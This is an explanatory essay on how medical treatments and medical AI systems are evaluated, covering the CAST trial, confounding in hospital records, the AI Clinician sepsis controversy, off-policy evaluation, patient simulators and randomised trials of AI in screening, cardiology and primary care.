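AlphaGo could play move 37 without convincing any professional that it was sound, because the worst possible result was a lost game. Doctors cannot try treatments this freely, because patients could be harmed. Freedman concludes that testing a treatment on patients is unethical if no expert supports it, and gives the discredited cancer remedy Laetrile as an example.

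This rule protects patients from quacks, and most treatments that every expert rejects probably deserve rejection. But the rule also lets expert opinion decide which treatments can be tested by their outcomes, so if all the experts are wrong about a treatment, the trial that could reveal their mistake never starts.

A bad treatment that every expert accepts can escape testing for the same reason. If the drug companies had convinced every cardiologist that suppressing extra beats saved lives, giving half of CAST's patients a placebo would have violated clinical equipoise. The trial was ethical by Freedman's standard because some experts still had doubts.

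His rule still permits a trial when experts don't yet disagree but are about to. Laboratory work, animal experiments or the records of patients who happened to receive an unusual treatment may persuade a few experts, and a trial can then persuade the rest. Records are weaker evidence than a trial because of confounding, but they only have to create doubt. If an AI system recommended a treatment no doctor believed in, evidence of this kind would have to persuade some experts before a trial could begin.

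Doctors had long thought beta-blockers dangerous for patients whose hearts already pump poorly, because the drugs weaken the heart's contractions. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, unexpected trial results led to the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure.

### The harm from leaving practices untested

The ethical case for caution about trials looks weaker if we also consider the patients outside them. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when CAST's results came out. If a quarter of them resembled the trial's patients and faced the same added risk, about 2,300 would have died of the drugs in ten months. In the trial, about 34 more patients died in the drug group than the placebo rate would predict.

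Testing Treatments cites a much higher estimate: tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak of the drugs' use. Even if all 200,000 people had faced the full added risk, the drugs would have caused only about 11,000 deaths a year, so the higher estimate must include many patients on other rhythm drugs or be based on a greater risk.

Joining the trial was also safer than taking the drugs outside it, because half of the participants received a placebo. Across both of CAST's groups, 5.4% of patients died, compared with 7.7% of those on the drugs. Participants didn't know when they joined that it would be safer, and in the propranolol trial the placebo group fared worse. But a patient whose doctor prescribes an untested drug is also taking part in an experiment, and without a comparison group, nobody learns from the result.

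Existing evidence might have prevented some of the deaths. *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) describes a trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which nine men died on the drug and one on placebo. If the groups were equal in size and the drug was harmless, a split at least that bad would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The trial finished in 1980, seven years before CAST began, but the researchers did not publish it until 1993. If trials had been registered in advance, as chess tournaments can be, others would at least have known that a result was missing.

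Doctors can also apply a trial's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts CAST's warning for patients who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors also avoided flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial did not study. Some of these patients may benefit from the drug, but only trials that include them could show whether they do.

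## 2015 to 2026: learning treatment from patient records

Trials like CAST take years, and each one compares only a few treatments. Hospitals record the treatments and outcomes of millions of patients who never join a trial. A program might learn from these records which treatments work, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games. But AlphaGo Zero chose its own moves, whereas doctors chose the treatments in the records, usually based on how ill the patient was.

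### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients with the same infection, half of them severely ill. One drug lowers the death rate for everybody, and doctors give it mainly to the severely ill:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
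| All | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

In the bottom row, patients who took the drug died almost twice as often. This is confounding, because doctors prescribed the drug more often to severely ill patients, who were already more likely to die.

An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can correct the comparison by calculating death rates separately for severe and mild cases, then averaging them according to each group's share of all patients. If everyone took the drug, the death rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If nobody took it, the rate would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The drug therefore prevents 75 deaths per 1,000 patients, although it appears from the raw totals to cause 150 extra deaths.

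The correction fails if the hospital did not record severity, or recorded it badly. A doctor may prescribe a drug because the patient looks grey and confused, but the database may not include those signs. More records of the same kind would not help. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out that no statistical test can verify that the records include every confounding factor. They advise researchers to ask clinicians what might be missing, so even a study of outcomes depends partly on expert opinion.

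### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models, neural networks. On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

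Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that hospitals usually sent those who had it straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

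A hospital that used this rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them the intensive care that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those asthma patients had also received intensive care, and so the rule would have made the model's predictions more accurate. The deaths in the records were real outcomes, but they showed how many patients die with the usual care, and the hospital needed to know how many would die at home.

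The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks' predictions for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

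Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of model on 14,199 of the patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model adds up risk scores for each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of features. A doctor can inspect each score as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. It learned the asthma rule too, and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. A user can delete or redraw a suspicious graph.

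Such repairs are only as good as the experts' judgement. A cardiologist in 1988 who saw a model linking encainide with more deaths might have assumed that sicker patients were taking it, and deleted a true warning. Whether a pattern needs repair also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) considers the original pneumonia model correct for insurers, who need to predict deaths under the usual care, but not for deciding how to treat patients.

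### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein, and often vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn the best doses from patients' survival. The method had five steps:

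1. The researchers took records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and set aside a fifth of them for testing. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, described by 48 variables.
2. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar condition, called states.
3. The researchers defined five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gave 25 possible actions.
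4. They counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, to recovery or to death, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who died, and calculated which action in each state had the highest expected reward.

The last step works backwards from the end, like a chess endgame database. If one action in a state leads to survival 70% of the time and another 80% of the time, their values are 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 and 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The program chooses the second action, gives the state a value of 60, and uses that value to compare actions in earlier states. Unlike an endgame database, which gets its transitions from the rules of chess, the program got them from counts of what had happened to patients.

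The researchers tested the AI's treatment rule on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They counted deaths in hospital because the records didn't cover 90 days. They estimated the value of the AI's rule at 84.5 and that of the doctors' own treatment at 56.9. On average, the AI recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

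No doctor had treated anyone by the AI's rule, so its value of 84.5 was an estimate based on patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. If we ignore a small discount for later rewards, a value of V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, which is 21.6% for the doctors and 7.8% for the AI. A fall of almost two thirds would be very surprising for a disease in which, as the researchers noted, attempts to find new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

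### Scoring a rule that nobody followed

Estimating how a treatment rule would have done from records of other treatment is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new rule recommends:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ w × R

Here N is the number of patients, R is a patient's reward and w is the patient's weight. The weight is the product of one ratio for each decision in the patient's stay. Each ratio is the probability that the new rule would choose the action taken, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it.

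For a single decision, suppose doctors gave a drug to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the new rule would give it to all of them. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 have a weight of 0. If 16 of the 20 survived, the estimated survival rate under the new rule is 5 × 16/100 = 80%. This estimate uses the treated patients to represent all 100, which is valid only if doctors did not choose them for reasons missing from the records.

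The more steps a treatment has, the fewer patients have records that match the rule throughout. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one patient in 2^10 = 1,024 is treated according to the rule at every step, and that patient gets a weight of 1,024. Among 3,855 patients, there would be about four such patients. If there were six and all survived, the formula would give a survival rate of 6 × 1,024/3,855, or 159%. Weighted importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, but the estimate still relies on only six patients.

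Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted method. They assumed that the AI's rule would choose an action other than the recommended one 1% of the time, so that one disagreement with the doctors would not reduce a patient's weight to zero. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, one disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. The estimate therefore depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to act as the AI recommended.

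### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

A few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, had shown how badly such estimates can go wrong. They trained a similar program on sepsis patients from the same database and tested it on 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of these patients had a weight above zero. The stays of those few lasted 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the program's rule. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

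They also scored obviously bad rules, and one of the weighted methods ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors highest. The only patients who counted towards this rule's score had received neither treatment, and most of them had never been very ill. A method that makes this mistake can't be trusted to rank subtler rules correctly.

A related fault was that the learned rule tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients, which a doctor would see at once made no sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program had almost no examples of what happens without aggressive treatment.

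Some researchers avoid weights and plot the death rate against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. If the fewest patients die where the gap is zero, the plot has a U shape, and the recommended dose seems best. The AI Clinician paper included such plots. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for rules that recommended random doses or no treatment. Patients who receive little of a drug are usually less ill, so a rule that recommends very low doses will appear to match the doses that survivors received.

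The recommended dose for a given patient also depended heavily on the random starting point the software used to sort patients into groups. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different starting points, the new recommendations matched the original ones only 26% of the time.

They advised evaluating only rules that stay close to what doctors already do, and warned against expecting AI to find in old records "an amazing treatment policy that was never tried by clinicians". This limit differs from the one that comes from judging AI by its agreement with experts. Records can show which of the doctors' choices worked best, and so help an average doctor act like the best ones, but they contain no results for a treatment as unusual as AlphaGo's move 37 because no patient received it.

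### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same warning sign in the AI Clinician paper's results. In most of the 500 versions of the model built for that paper, a rule of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring was unfair to doctors because when a very sick patient died despite good care, the death counted against the doctors but hardly affected the AI's score if the AI would have chosen different doses.

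They also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it. The critics built their own version with one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients, and showed a case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

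Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected, fairly, that this was a different model, trained only on patients who had received both treatments, and that one selected case proves little. They agreed that the no-treatment rule scored well because the method kept only the healthiest patients, but argued that this could not explain the AI's high score, since the AI recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

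That answer is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI had not just learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched its rule were typical of the rest. The researchers added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. Even so, doctors may never have given a whole course of treatment that followed the rule. If they chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, about one patient in 10 trillion would be treated according to the rule for ten steps.

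They also reported that their model of how patients move between states predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' doses, against an actual rate of 22.5%. This comparison did not test what would happen under the AI's doses.

Their reply was stronger on the choice of reward. The critics wanted to reward the program for keeping blood pressure up, because survival after 90 days is weak evidence about the effect of any one dose. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes reduced long-term survival in trials. CAST is a good reason to take this argument seriously. They also said the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and needed testing on new patients.

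### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a much narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second one, vasopressin. The researchers trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, using data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, a score for organ damage and the level of lactate, a chemical that builds up in shock.

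The researchers then compared the learned rule with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When the doctors' action matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (plausible range 9% to 27%), after adjusting for recorded differences between patients such as blood pressure and organ damage. Three simpler rules, including one that started vasopressin when lactate passed a fixed level, did worse than the doctors.

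The researchers also calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. Deaths were common, so they converted the odds ratio of 0.81 to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root, 0.9. Turned upside down, this is 1.11, and the standard formula gives

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if it changed both the chance of death and the chance of treatment matching the rule by a factor of 1.46. At the cautious end of the range, an odds ratio of 0.91, a factor of only about 1.27 would be enough. In the example at the start of this section, severe illness made the drug four times as likely and death at least five times as likely. The study had adjusted for recorded severity, but it had no data on the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. An attentive team might control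 the infection sooner and also start vasopressin sooner, and the rule's estimated benefit would then include the effects of both.

Some of the researchers' own checks weakened the result. When they added hospital and intensive care unit features to the analysis at one of the three hospital groups, the reduction in odds was 13%, with an uncertainty range that just included no benefit. The link with survival was also no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks or weighted all parts of the reward equally. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour.

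Randomised trials of vasopressin had been less encouraging. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that in VASST, the largest, 35.4% of patients given vasopressin as well as norepinephrine died within 28 days, compared with 39.3% of those given norepinephrine alone. The trial had 778 patients, so the true difference could be anything from about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients to three more. Across the combined trials, the death rate was 5% lower with this type of drug, with a range from 13% lower to 4% higher. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, therefore advises caution about the larger benefit in the 2025 study.

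The trials tested whether to add vasopressin, not when to start it, so they do not contradict the learned rule. In VASST, patients who needed less norepinephrine seemed to benefit more. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* gives their 28-day death rates as 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without. This fits the idea of starting early, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one subgroup of a trial that found no overall difference.

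Timing in ordinary records is also easy to misread. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, notes that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, and attributes this to how ill they were by then. The late start itself may have done no harm. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that the 2025 study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

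A randomised trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is comparing starting vasopressin early with starting it late. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how the hospitals switch between the two strategies in random order. Doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 on the norepinephrine scale in the table under the early strategy, and 0.4 under the late one. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial should show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it does not test the learned rule, which also uses lactate and organ damage.

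If the true death rates were those seen in VASST, the trial would need about 2,400 patients per group, according to the formula for trial size. It would need more if doctors depart from the assigned strategy or if patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model that only predicts outcomes can still change them when doctors act on its predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and offers radiotherapy only to patients with good predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond best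 to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from patients it would have helped.

With invented figures and equal numbers of patients in each group, the six-month survival rates might be:

| Policy | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

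Survival has fallen by ten percentage points, yet the model has become better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who don't. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would conclude that it was working well. Doctors do sometimes withhold treatment in this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with poor prospects from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

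Accuracy can also fall because a model is helping. For example, half of a clinic's patients might have a 40% risk of a heart attack and the other half a 10% risk. If a model identifies the high-risk patients and doctors give them a drug that cuts their risk to 15%, heart attacks fall from 25% of all patients to 12.5%. But the model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56, because the high-risk patients are now nearly as safe as the others. If the clinic withdrew the model for being inaccurate, the heart attack rate would rise back to 25%.

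van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case with two groups of patients, that a model whose predicted risks match the real ones both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. If the risks haven't changed, using the model hasn't changed anyone's outcome. To learn whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare how patients fare with it and without it.

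If hospitals had followed the asthma rule and sent asthma patients home, more of them would have died, and those deaths would have shown that the prediction of low risk was wrong. Harm from the radiotherapy model is harder to detect because the patients affected are the ones it predicted would die, so their deaths match its predictions.

### Simulated patients

Developers can avoid experimenting on people by building a simulated patient. The best-known example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the pancreas makes too little insulin to control blood glucose. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of programs that control insulin pumps, as *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes. Its equations describe how glucose moves from the stomach into the blood and how insulin lowers it, and other parts simulate sensor and pump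 errors. Its developers created 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by drawing values for the equations from distributions that describe real people with the disease.

A simulator can run a day of treatment for one patient in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so a year for all 300 virtual patients takes about two and a half days on one computer. A tester can also reset the same virtual patient to breakfast time and try a different dose to see what would have happened.

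But this is only what the equations predict would have happened. A Go simulator applies the rules of the game, so a stone it removes is really captured, whereas a patient simulator is a model fitted to measurements and can be wrong. The 2008 and 2013 versions of the diabetes simulator left out how the body's response to insulin changes during the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A program trained on these versions could not learn from them to treat breakfast differently. The developers corrected the fault in a later version, using measurements of how real people absorb a meal.

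Simulators are therefore more useful for rejecting a bad program than for approving a good one. A controller that lets virtual patients' glucose fall dangerously low probably isn't worth testing on people, but one that succeeds may have learned something true only of the simulator. The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal testing but not for human trials. Developers still use the simulator to test new methods. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tried a reinforcement learning controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children.

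Diabetes is also unusually well suited to simulation, because sensors measure glucose throughout the day and developers can compare each prediction with a real reading. In sepsis, the outcome that matters comes only once, after many decisions. Gottesman and colleagues used their own sepsis model as a simulator to score the treatment rule it had produced, and got a value of about 70. Because they discounted later rewards, a hospital where every patient survived a stay of normal length would have scored about 50. To reach 70, the model had to predict that every patient would survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

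## 2023 to 2026: medical AI judged by patients' outcomes and by clinicians

Unlike the AI Clinician's treatment rule, some medical AI systems have been tested in randomised trials, medicine's closest equivalent to a match between an engine and a master. Few of these trials measure deaths. *When medical AI is lifesaving* (Topol, 2024) describes a review of 88 randomised trials of medical AI. Most measured an intermediate step, such as finding a polyp in the bowel, and none had deaths as its main outcome.

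### Mammograms in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas, so the trial tested radiologists using AI rather than AI alone.

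The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. Counting the cancers found at screening would not have been enough, because a program can raise that count by finding tumours that would never have harmed anyone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more.

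The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. If the measured rates are the true ones, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group to show that it does, according to the usual formula for trial size.

Radiologists with AI found more cancers at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives interim figures of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 women, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0, and reports that radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI.

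Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The rates above give almost the same figures:

- with AI, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
- without AI, 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

If AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would have been found at the next round, so the women may benefit from earlier treatment, but others may have been harmless.

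The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but a tumour that grows too slowly to matter can also be small and confined to the breast. The interval cancers give some further support, because they included 38 larger tumours in the AI group and 48 in the other group, though chance could easily produce that difference. The published results don't include deaths from breast cancer.

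### Warnings from heart recordings in Taiwan

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, counted deaths. Their program uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. It learned from patients' survival rather than from cardiologists' opinions of the recordings.

The trial included 15,965 patients treated by 39 doctors at two hospitals. Researchers randomly chose whether each patient's doctor would receive the program's report, which carried a warning if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of people. About a tenth of hospital patients score that high, because they are sicker than the general population. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose doctors were assigned to receive the report had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one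 fewer death for every 140 patients. The death rate was 17% lower, with a plausible range from 1% to 30%.

The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk recordings, whose death rate was 31% lower in the alert group than in the other group. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which makes it more believable that the warnings saved lives, though the researchers could not fully explain how. Only 0.2% of these patients died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of high-risk patients in the other group. If a tenth of all patients were high-risk, that is about two deaths against 19. A warning message is unlikely to prevent nine out of ten cardiac deaths, so luck probably exaggerated the effect.

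This trial also tested doctors using AI. The program could only warn the doctors, who chose the treatment. The researchers checked the program's predictions in the group whose doctors saw no alerts, because treatment prompted by an alert might prevent the predicted outcome and make a correct alert look wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, found no other randomised trial with a reduction in deaths as its main result. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a different ECG program, which looked for hearts that pump weakly, and found no effect on deaths. With the program, 4.3% of patients died, compared with 4.5% without it. Doctors ordered heart ultrasound scans for about 17% of patients in both groups, and the alerts were unlikely to affect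 deaths if they didn't change what doctors did.

A much larger trial, with 43,234 patients, tested ECG alerts for heart attacks. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, the typical time from arrival at the emergency department to reopening the blocked artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. Faster treatment probably helps patients, but time to treatment is a surrogate endpoint that stands in for their health outcomes.

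### An AI coach against human coaches

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of lifestyle coaching for adults at risk of type 2 diabetes. The trial compared referral to a fully automated AI programme with referral to one led by human coaches. Participants succeeded if they met targets based on weight, physical activity and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months.

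*AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention App Provides Similar Results to Human-Led Program* (Gamble, 2025) reports that 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-led group succeeded. The trial had only 368 participants, so if the groups were equal in size, the true difference could be nearly ten percentage points in either direction.

According to HealthDay's *AI Diabetes Prevention Program Yields Similar Results as Human Led Program*, 93.4% of people offered the AI programme started it, compared with 82.7% for the human-led one. Assuming that only people who started could succeed, about 34% of those who started the AI programme succeeded, compared with about 39% of those who started with human coaches. The app's coaching may therefore have been slightly less effective, but the app may have made up for this by being easier to start. Differences in motivation between the two groups of starters may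 also explain the gap in their success rates.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) announced that the app reduced the risk of diabetes about as much as human-led programmes did. This claim goes further than the trial, which measured signs of lower risk but not whether participants later developed diabetes.

### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

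Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o during the visit. The officer then sees a green, yellow or red signal. If it is red, the officer must read the advice before continuing, but still makes every decision.

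*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after their visits. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse the data.

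| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors found a diagnostic error | 35% | 29% |
| Doctors found a treatment error | 57% | 49% |
| Patient did not feel better | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Patient went to another clinic unprompted | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The error rates in the table are calculated from the reported reductions of 16% and 13% and the number of visits per error avoided. Those reductions were statistically significant, but the differences in patients' outcomes were not. About 60% of patients had no outcome recorded.

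The doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet over 95% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Many common illnesses clear up even after poor treatment, so feeling better is a weak test of care. Some of the errors may also have been too small to matter.

The doctors often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement can't explain the improvement, because it would only obscure a difference between the groups. A more serious concern is that the doctors graded written records. By the end of the study, officers with AI typically wrote notes of 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care.

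The measured drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%, when OpenAI's models graded the same kind of records. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

One of the patient measures, whether patients sought care elsewhere after a visit, was misleading too. Only 7.9% did so when a doctor judged the medication inappropriate, compared with 12.3% when all the medication was appropriate. A patient who wants an antibiotic may leave satisfied with one they don't need. The doctors' grades were better evidence of whether the medication was appropriate.

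### The follow-up trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly chose which officers had the tool. They phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with fewer than 1% of them.

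The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

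The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 310 in the AI group and 723 in the other. Comparing officers within the same clinic is sensible, but a result whose direction depends on this adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

The trial was also too small for the effect it may have found. Its designers planned for AI to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or a fall from about 2% to 1.5%. The formula for trial size gives

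n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

patients per group. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, for which the designers allowed 50% more. The total is then about 32,000, more than three times the actual number.

Experts again rated care with AI higher. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Narrower checks did not show the same benefit. Among feverish patients, antibiotic decisions were correct for 42% with AI and 46% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

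Treatment failure was partly a matter of opinion, since two of the panel's doctors decided whether each reported event counted. They didn't know which group the patient was in, so they could not favour the tool, but their verdict is still less clear-cut than a checkmate. Death and hospital admission leave less room for judgement, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

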